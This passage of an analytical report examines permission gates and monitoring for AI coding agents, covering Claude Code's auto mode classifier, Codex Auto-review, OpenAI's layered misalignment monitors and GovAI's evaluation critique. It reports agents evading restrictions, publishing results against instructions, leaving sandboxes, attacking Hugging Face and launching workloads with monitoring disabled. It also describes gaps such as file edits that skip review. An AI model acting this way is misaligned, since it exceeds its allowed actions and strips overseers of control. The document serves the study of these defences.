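| Bypassing review or affecting others | Deploying to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

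The rules concern what an action does, however the agent words the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. A few exceptions allow harmless actions, such as installing packages the project already lists. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add their company's servers and storage.

After applying the rules and exceptions, the classifier had to decide whether the user had authorised the specific action. A connection with the user's goal was not enough. Anything the agent chose on its own counted as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" did not count as an instruction.

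To make these decisions, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own text because it might include false claims, such as that the user had already approved something. It also removed tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If a malicious page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the agent's command but not the page.

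Without tool results, the classifier sometimes lacks evidence it needs. Suppose the agent cancels job abc123, which the user never mentioned. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The removed text could in principle raise the best achievable accuracy, but the classifier did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks the shorter transcript is easier to follow and leaves the agent less room to frame its own conduct. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

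The agent itself still reads web pages and files, so a separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Agents can also delegate work to subagents, where the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's whole history of actions when it finishes.

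When the classifier blocked an action, the agent received the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, Claude Code stopped the agent and escalated to the user. If no user was present, it ended the process instead.

### "Clean up old branches"

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user types "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern to match the old-looking ones, and issues a command to delete them. The command is not on the allowlist and does not edit a project file, so it goes to the classifier.

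The fast filter receives the user's request and the delete command, but not the list of branches. It should flag the command because deleting remote branches can destroy other people's work. The reasoning stage then finds that the deletion matches a block rule and that no exception applies. The user asked for a clean-up but may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the classifier blocks the command. The agent can propose deleting only local branches or ask the user. If the user replies with the names of the remote branches to delete, they have consented to the same command.

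### The arithmetic of two stages

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first, used to measure false positives, contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Real calls: harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
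|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions that the fast filter flags. It reduces false positives by releasing some of these actions, but it increases misses because it can wrongly release a harmful one and can't catch any that the filter let through.

Let r be the share of false alarms that the reasoning stage upholds, and s the share of true alarms that it releases by mistake. The rates for both stages together are then:

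false positives = 8.5% × r

misses = 6.6% + 93.4% × s

Setting these equal to 0.4% and 17% gives r ≈ 5% and s ≈ 11%. The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had correctly stopped. On the synthetic leaks, it releases only about 4%. Even a perfect reasoning stage couldn't bring the miss rate on the overeager set below the filter's 6.6%.

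Suppose the classifier checks 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The fast filter alone would flag about 9 of the harmful actions, along with about 849 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would cut the harmless actions flagged to about 40, but would also cut the harmful ones flagged to about 8.

This trade reduces total losses under the figures used earlier, where a harmful action counts as a loss of 10,000 and blocking a harmless one as a loss of 50. The extra miss adds about 10,400 in losses, while the avoided blocks save about 40,000. With the same figures, the reasoning stage would increase total losses if more than about 1 in 260 checked actions were harmful.

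Blocking a harmless action may deserve a weight much lower than 50 in auto mode, because the agent usually tries another way. With a weight of 5, the fast filter alone would be the better choice in this example. But wrong blocks also count toward the limit of 20 denials, which raises the weight again. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, on average, and the user would have to answer prompts again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions.

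### How firm the 17% is

With 52 cases, a miss rate of 17% means about 9 misses. A common way to express the uncertainty is to find every true miss rate p that is compatible with this result, using the condition:

|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

The classifier could miss anywhere from about 9% to 30% of dangerous actions. The filter's 6.6% is just as uncertain. It corresponds to 3.4 cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs.

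This range accounts only for random sampling error. All 52 overeager actions in the set were ones that someone noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher. The set of attempted leaks is larger, so its range is narrower (4.4% to 7.3%), but Anthropic generated those attempts, and real ones may look different.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as standing permission.

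The split of misses between the two stages is consistent with this explanation. The fast filter accounts for 6.6 points of the 17% miss rate. The other 10.4 points come from dangerous actions that the filter flagged but the reasoning stage released, and apparent consent is an obvious reason to release an action that breaks a block rule. A force-push is easy to recognise from the command, but deciding whether the user agreed to it can require judging how much a vague sentence authorises. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

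Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check. It says the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each prompt carefully, and it advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### A test built from ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks designed to make the user's consent hard to read. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart failing services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and whether they concerned production systems. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling the user's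 own job but not a colleague's with nearly the same name.

The agent, also Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with mock command-line tools and attempted 253 state-changing actions. A Claude Opus model labelled each action as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
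| 160 checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 unchecked file edits | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

File edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Each test project kept a record of its jobs, services or stored objects in an ordinary file. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened jobs.json and removed the entry. Auto mode treated this as a routine project edit. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier.

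Almost all of these edits came from the task of deleting stored files, where auto mode missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions. Excluding that task, it missed 37 of 58, or 64%. It let through 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions, even though Anthropic had given branch deletion as an example of what it would block. The study suggests this is because deleting a single named branch looks routine, even when the branch belongs to someone else, whereas deleting many remote branches at once looks dangerous.

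The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues caution that part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. In production settings, the classifier missed a smaller share of unauthorised actions (74.7%, against 88.1% elsewhere) but blocked a larger share of authorised ones (34.8%, against 9.2%).

They also ran the same requests with no gate. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks. Most of the benefit came from restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

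The 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 actions come from ordinary work in which an agent overreached badly enough for someone to notice. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted every action on a forbidden target, however small the damage. Their 81% also includes edits that never reached the classifier. They note that neither their 81% nor their 70.3% should be treated as an estimate for normal use.

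For some of these requests, no classifier could have done much better with the same input. The user's message and the command may both look right, while the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier command, which auto mode removes from the classifier's input. A separate program that looks up the job's owner would help more than a better model.

In the test, removing a line from jobs.json cancelled the job. On a real cluster it usually wouldn't, and a user could often restore the line from version control. But the gap does exist in projects where configuration changes go straight to a live system. The study also covers only one agent model, with one run per request, and auto mode as it stood in April 2026.

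### The evidence for making it the default

On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that auto mode should be compared with how people actually use permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Anthropic supports the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, two outside evaluations and an analysis of real sessions.

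Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

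The main result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines these unseen attacks with the ones Apollo had shared. The shared attacks make the improvement look larger because Anthropic had used them to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also began at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 8%, still a clear improvement. Anthropic describes the work as a joint pilot but doesn't say who paid for it. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

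Anthropic commissioned the other outside evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or stolen a password.

| Agent and model | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
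| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

These results provide very little evidence about auto mode itself. An average of 0.09% across three models is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left almost none for the gate to block. OpenAI's reviewer faced far more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped about two-thirds of them.

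The comparison between the companies also has problems. The testers optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. These attacks might carry over to newer Claude models, which would make the test harder for Claude, or Anthropic might already have trained the newer models to resist similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a high setting. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built without the safeguards in the companies' own versions. OpenAI also updated its reviewer before the results came out.

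A result of zero also doesn't prove that attacks never work. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.4% of the time, all 720 attempts against a model would still fail in about one test out of twenty. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If 4% of all possible scenarios worked every time, a random selection of 72 would contain none of them about as often. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher later in August reported successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in a small number of trials.

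The analysis of real use covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

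Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the mode may affect how often a session is flagged. If 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, those percentages would mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Without the total number of sessions in each mode, the figures do not show which mode is safer overall.

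Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual review because their work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. Anthropic ran this analysis itself, on its own customers' data, and used a model to do the grading.

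Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of session records at Gusto contain a denial, which she treats as evidence that the classifier is working. False alarms alone could produce that number. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. The customers she interviewed don't rely on the classifier alone. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, and an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

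### The current default settings

Auto mode has been the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan since version 2.1.283, as *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) confirmed in November 2026. Sessions start in manual mode if an administrator has disabled auto mode or if the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Scripts that run Claude Code without a user also start in manual mode, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for that approval. A repository's own settings files cannot switch auto mode on. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

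Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes a gate that keeps the March structure but differs in several details:

| | March 2026 | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier model | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
| Classifier's input | User messages and tool calls | Also the project's instruction file and, before some destructive commands, a list of unsaved work |
| Push to the main branch | Blocked | Allowed, subject to rules on content |
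| Project file edits | No classifier check | No classifier check, except for protected files |
| Limit of 3 or 20 denials, no user present | The process ends | The agent continues without the blocked action |

When a user is present, Claude Code still returns to permission prompts after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, and users cannot change these limits. If the company's server is responsible for reviewing an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

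The rules on user consent are now more exact. A hard rule blocks sending private data outside, and no user permission can override it. Users can override other block rules by specifically describing the action. For a force-push, the message has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough, and the approval normally covers one action. The classifier also enforces a user's prohibitions, such as "don't push", but it takes them from the conversation each time, so they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen. Its August article doesn't include a new test on the 52 overeager actions, so it is unclear whether the stricter wording has reduced the misses.

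Users can tighten the defaults. Narrow rules that allow particular shell commands still apply before the classifier, so a matching command may run with a destructive argument that the classifier never checks. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends these rules and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

That setting does not cover file edits, so edits inside the project directory still skip the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) kept this behaviour when it ran a recent version of auto mode as a baseline, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic's list of protected files includes Git's internal records and Claude Code's own settings, but not a file such as jobs.json. A team whose project files control a live system can add a rule that makes the agent ask before editing them.

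## OpenAI: review at the sandbox boundary and monitoring of whole runs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also lets edits to project files run without review, because it is designed to let actions inside a sandbox run freely. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files Codex can change and which network addresses it can reach. Codex has to ask for approval to do anything outside it. A person had to answer these requests until April 2026, when OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent answers in the person's place.

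*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI built auto-review. By default, Codex can read files, edit them in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Many of its requests to do more are mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a short script, and each one halts a long task. Some users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. Others approved requests they didn't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had a standing rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program an agent could write.

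### Ten thousand actions

To illustrate the design, Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent acts inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The agent asks to act outside it, and the reviewer approves | 713 |
| The reviewer denies the request, and the agent finds a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denies the request, and the agent stops to ask the user | 3 |

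In manual mode, the user would have to answer all 720 requests, which would take four hours at twenty seconds each. With Auto-review, the user answers three, which takes a minute. The proportions depend on the kind of work and the sandbox settings.

Suppose a user asks Codex to update a library. The agent edits the project and runs its tests inside the sandbox, then needs to download the new version. The sandbox blocks the network request, so Codex asks to make it outside the sandbox. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing facts, but rarely does. It would probably approve a download from the library's usual source and should deny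 a request to run code from an unknown address.

Under the default policy, the reviewer should deny leaks of private data, searches for passwords, broad or lasting reductions in security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. An explicit request from the user can justify some risky actions.

Codex's reviewer therefore has evidence that Claude Code's classifier lacks, such as the output of an earlier command that shows who owns job abc123. But the reviewer also sees any instructions planted in that output and any misleading messages from the agent. Anthropic's classifier did worse with this extra material, and some attacks in the Trajectory Labs comparison got past Codex's reviewer.

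After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It may continue only if it finds a materially safer way. Otherwise it must ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. A harmless agent should almost never reach either limit. If the reviewer wrongly denied 1% of requests at random, the agent would average half a denial per 50 reviews. By contrast, Claude Code limits total denials to 20, which false alarms alone will eventually use up in a long session.

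Users can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and only for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action. These limits guard against a mistake that caused some of Claude Code's misses, where the classifier treated a single approval as standing permission.

### Real requests and synthetic dangers

OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests from its own employees' sessions and on dangerous actions, most of which the company had to invent. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. More powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

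| Test cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | The reviewer approves | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | The reviewer denies | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run remote code, leak secrets or upload data | The reviewer denies | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections of every type | The reviewer denies | 90.2% |
| Hard runs from MonitoringBench, a test set for monitors | The reviewer would deny at least one action in the run | 96.1% |

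The 99.3% figure excludes attacks that delete or tamper with data. If those made up two-fifths of all the injection cases, the reviewer would have denied only about 77% of the total. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it mostly allowed these actions because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but then the cases are a poor test of how the reviewer handles serious deletions.

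The MonitoringBench figure is also generous because any denial in a run counts as a success, even if the denied step was harmless. A reviewer that denied 1% of actions at random would succeed on 39% of 50-action runs.

The remaining 0.9% of real requests is not quite a false-positive rate either, because users who approve without reading also approve dangerous requests, which the reviewer is right to deny. The 7 denials in the snapshot are similarly ambiguous and could be either false alarms or correct denials. If the reviewer wrongly denies 0.9% of harmless requests, six or seven false alarms would be expected. If all 7 requests were dangerous and the reviewer catches 90% of such requests, it probably let about one more through.

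OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. With synthetic cases, testers can check whether the reviewer recognises a known type of danger, whether an update has made the reviewer worse, and which of two models does better on the same cases. These tests don't measure how often danger occurs in real use, because the testers decide how many dangerous cases to write.

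The invented test cases also can't establish what share of real dangerous requests the reviewer would catch, unless the real requests resemble them. Suppose the reviewer denies 95% of blatant cases and 50% of ambiguous ones. It would score 90.5% on a test set in which nine-tenths of the cases are blatant, but would catch only 72.5% of real dangerous requests if those were evenly split between the two kinds. Adding more test cases in the same proportions would reduce the statistical error, but the score would stay near 90.5%.

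### The boundary as a signal

Checking whether an action crosses the sandbox boundary doesn't require a language model. For an edit, the rule is whether it falls inside the allowed folder. An agent can't argue its way past that rule, although it may find a flaw in the sandbox. Because of this check, the reviewer doesn't have to review 93% of the actions in the snapshot.

The boundary also limits how much damage an action can do. With the figures used earlier, an action is worth monitoring once its chance of harm reaches 1 in 4,000. If a sandbox caps the loss at 200 instead of 10,000, that threshold rises to 1 in 80. An operator can then let many more actions run unmonitored without knowing anything more about the agent.

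The boundary's effectiveness depends on where the operator draws it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own settings. Codex can reach expected network addresses, can't reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A few harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without review, while rules block certain dangerous commands or hold them for approval. Administrators can enforce requirements that users can't override. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises allowing a specific folder or command, because a rule as broad as "python" can remove the boundary altogether.

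But an action's location is weak evidence of its purpose. An agent can write a back door into the code, falsify a test or delete a day's unsaved work without leaving the project folder. The edit to jobs.json that got past Claude Code's classifier would also get past Auto-review if the file lay inside the sandbox. Some of this harm spreads later, when a person accepts and deploys the code.

Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent. Such a model can make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Human and automated testers acting as attackers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

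OpenAI also tests whether a model respects a denial. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes office tasks that begin just after Auto-review has refused a request. The agent fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a misconfigured setting to avoid review, and passes if it stops or looks for a safer way. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is good evidence, but only about the situations OpenAI thought to build. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, to be combined with monitoring and adversarial audits.

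### From single actions to whole runs

Monitored execution catches some of what a boundary misses. The action runs, and a monitor, usually another language model, reads the sequence of actions during the run or afterwards. It flags anything suspicious, and people decide how to respond. OpenAI had a simple version in May 2026. When security software raised an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent read the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool results and the approval decisions. It passed its analysis to the security team, which had to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from real problems.

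OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that exposed the weakness of judging each action separately. The model was built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

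OpenAI concluded that each step in a run can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to a result nobody would have approved. A model that works for long enough can also learn what an approval system fails to catch.

An example with invented numbers shows what a monitor gains by reading the whole sequence. Suppose a mildly suspicious sign, such as a second attempt at something the sandbox has refused, appears in 5% of an ordinary agent's steps and 20% of the steps of an agent trying to evade a restriction. A gate that stops every step with the sign would stop 20% of the evasive agent's steps and 5% of the ordinary agent's. If the steps are independent, a monitor that counts the signs over 50 steps and raises an alarm at seven would flag about 90% of evasive runs and 1.2% of ordinary ones.

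This accuracy takes time because an evasive agent takes 35 steps, on average, to produce seven signs, and almost all of those steps have run by then. The method also works only if the agent keeps evading.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that checks the run as it progresses for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, which in effect moves the run between tiers while it is under way. The user can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

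To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. The test was limited because the model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected one.

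### Monitoring more of the company's own agents

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover. OpenAI acknowledged in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

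The replacement works in stages, with inexpensive checks first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out four layers in October.

| Layer | What does the checking | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, and code it can run in isolation |
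| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network logs and other records |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, internal Codex sessions and frontier training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checking long turns at least every 30 minutes. At layer 2, security investigators look for cases that may need intervention, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.

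People make the final decision. Under the August rules, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Many monitoring arrangements would instead let the activity continue until someone proved that something was wrong.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. For comparison, the reviewer in the Codex snapshot had to judge only 7% of the actions. Monitoring less would save money, but the July incident began in a place that OpenAI had left out of its monitoring.

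By October, OpenAI was monitoring all reinforcement learning training runs, evaluations and tool-using environments for models at least as capable as Astra, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The monitoring also covered all internal Codex traffic and most work by models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI reports that it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had first left their sandbox. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also built the new system knowing what had happened in the incident.

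The other result comes from live use in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was still going, so the team could intervene. One success in real conditions is better evidence than a replay, but it doesn't show how many similar cases the monitors missed.

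The wider coverage still had a gap in October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents had several times launched new workloads with monitoring turned off, so OpenAI could monitor the agents but not the workloads they had started. OpenAI, which requires Auto-review for all internal Codex use, specifically instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, so review before execution helps protect the monitoring that follows. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety argument for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that do not meet this requirement.

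OpenAI now applies a similar system to all external use of Astra in which the model has tools, and says it can automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. When a program uses Astra through the API, there is no such option and the task stops. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive in an unattended program than in a chat window, even when the monitor is the same.

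### How to evaluate monitoring after the fact

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how companies test this kind of monitoring. "Offline" means that the monitor reads a transcript after the actions have run. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies GovAI knows to have published on the subject. Both write synthetic transcripts of harmful things a misaligned model might do and count how many the monitor flags.

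A monitor's detection rate can overstate how many attacks get a response. Some activity never reaches the monitor, later filters may discard a correct flag, and a human reviewer may dismiss a flag that gets through. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity. Of the attacks in that activity, the monitor flags 95%, but only 80% reach a reviewer after the later filters. The reviewer escalates 90% of those. The company could truthfully report a 95% detection rate, although its staff would respond to only about 65% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). GovAI finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters.

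OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, 100 harmful runs might include 40 obvious ones and 60 subtle ones, and employees might report 20 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 40 obvious runs and 6 of the subtle ones would flag every run that employees reported but miss 54 harmful runs.

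GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

GovAI also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks realistic, because the two shares for these attacks mean little otherwise. OpenAI's August and October accounts provide part of the list, including the categories of work under monitoring and the delays in two cases.

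Outsiders can check directly what a company's monitoring covers if the company gives them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers and test, among other things, whether agents can route their activity around the monitors. The paper cites a pilot at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed calls by subagents entirely. Tests on synthetic transcripts would not have exposed either gap, because testers hand those transcripts straight to the monitor.

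OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass as harmless, which can reveal another kind of miss. If the later checks find 3 harmful cases in that sample, about 60 probably exist in all the activity the probes passed. Synthetic attacks can't provide this estimate of missed harm in real traffic, but it counts only harm that the later checks recognise. Sampling is also a weak defence against rare events, because a type of misconduct that the probes always miss has to occur 14 times before the sample is more likely than not to include it.

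### Checking before and after an action

| | Check before the action | Monitor during the run | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the work | Each checked action waits | None, unless the monitor pauses the run | None |
| Available context | The history so far and the proposed action | The growing sequence and its results | The whole run, its results and outside records |
| Use when harm is irreversible | Can prevent it | Can stop what hasn't happened yet | Can only inform the response and later safeguards |

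Holding an action for review slows the agent's work, but a delay in responding after the action gives harm time to spread. If a loss builds up evenly over ten hours and a team stops the run after one hour, monitoring averts 90% of it. If the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, the whole loss may occur in a second, and a 30-minute target for alerts, though useful against the gradual loss, is almost useless. The 30 minutes in OpenAI's target also start only when the monitoring system has surfaced the activity, so a long turn before the next check adds to the delay.

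Later checks have more evidence. Auto-review must judge a request before anyone knows what it will do, while an investigator can read the results and compare them with network logs. The logs matter because transcripts can be wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that during the Hugging Face incident, the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what the agents had done. Any monitor that read only the transcript, however capable, would have judged a false record.

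The two kinds of check also differ in what the agent learns from them. Auto-review gives a reason when it denies an action, which helps an honest agent find a safer route but also gives an evasive agent a hint about what the reviewer looks for. For tests of agents, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring", which sends findings to human overseers through a separate channel and never to the agent. This gives the agent less information it could use to adapt, but also no correction. The agent may still work out that it is being observed, so the paper requires controls that can stop unsafe activity without the agent's cooperation.

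Using both checks helps most when they fail on different actions. Suppose a gate misses 10 of 100 harmful actions and a monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions that reach it in time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2 harmful actions escape both. But if 6 of the 10 look harmless to any model that reads the transcript, the monitor can catch only about 3 of the other 4, and about 7 escape. A second model with the same evidence would add little, so OpenAI's use of activations and network logs may matter more than the number of layers.

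## Meta's RADAR: risk scores that decide which code changes need a human

There is rarely good evidence of how likely an action is to cause harm, because harm is rare and hard to trace to a single action. Meta has unusually good evidence for code changes, because when a serious fault reaches users, its experts trace the cause, which is often a particular change. Meta trained a model on the records of these faults to score new changes, and the score now helps decide whether a person has to review them.

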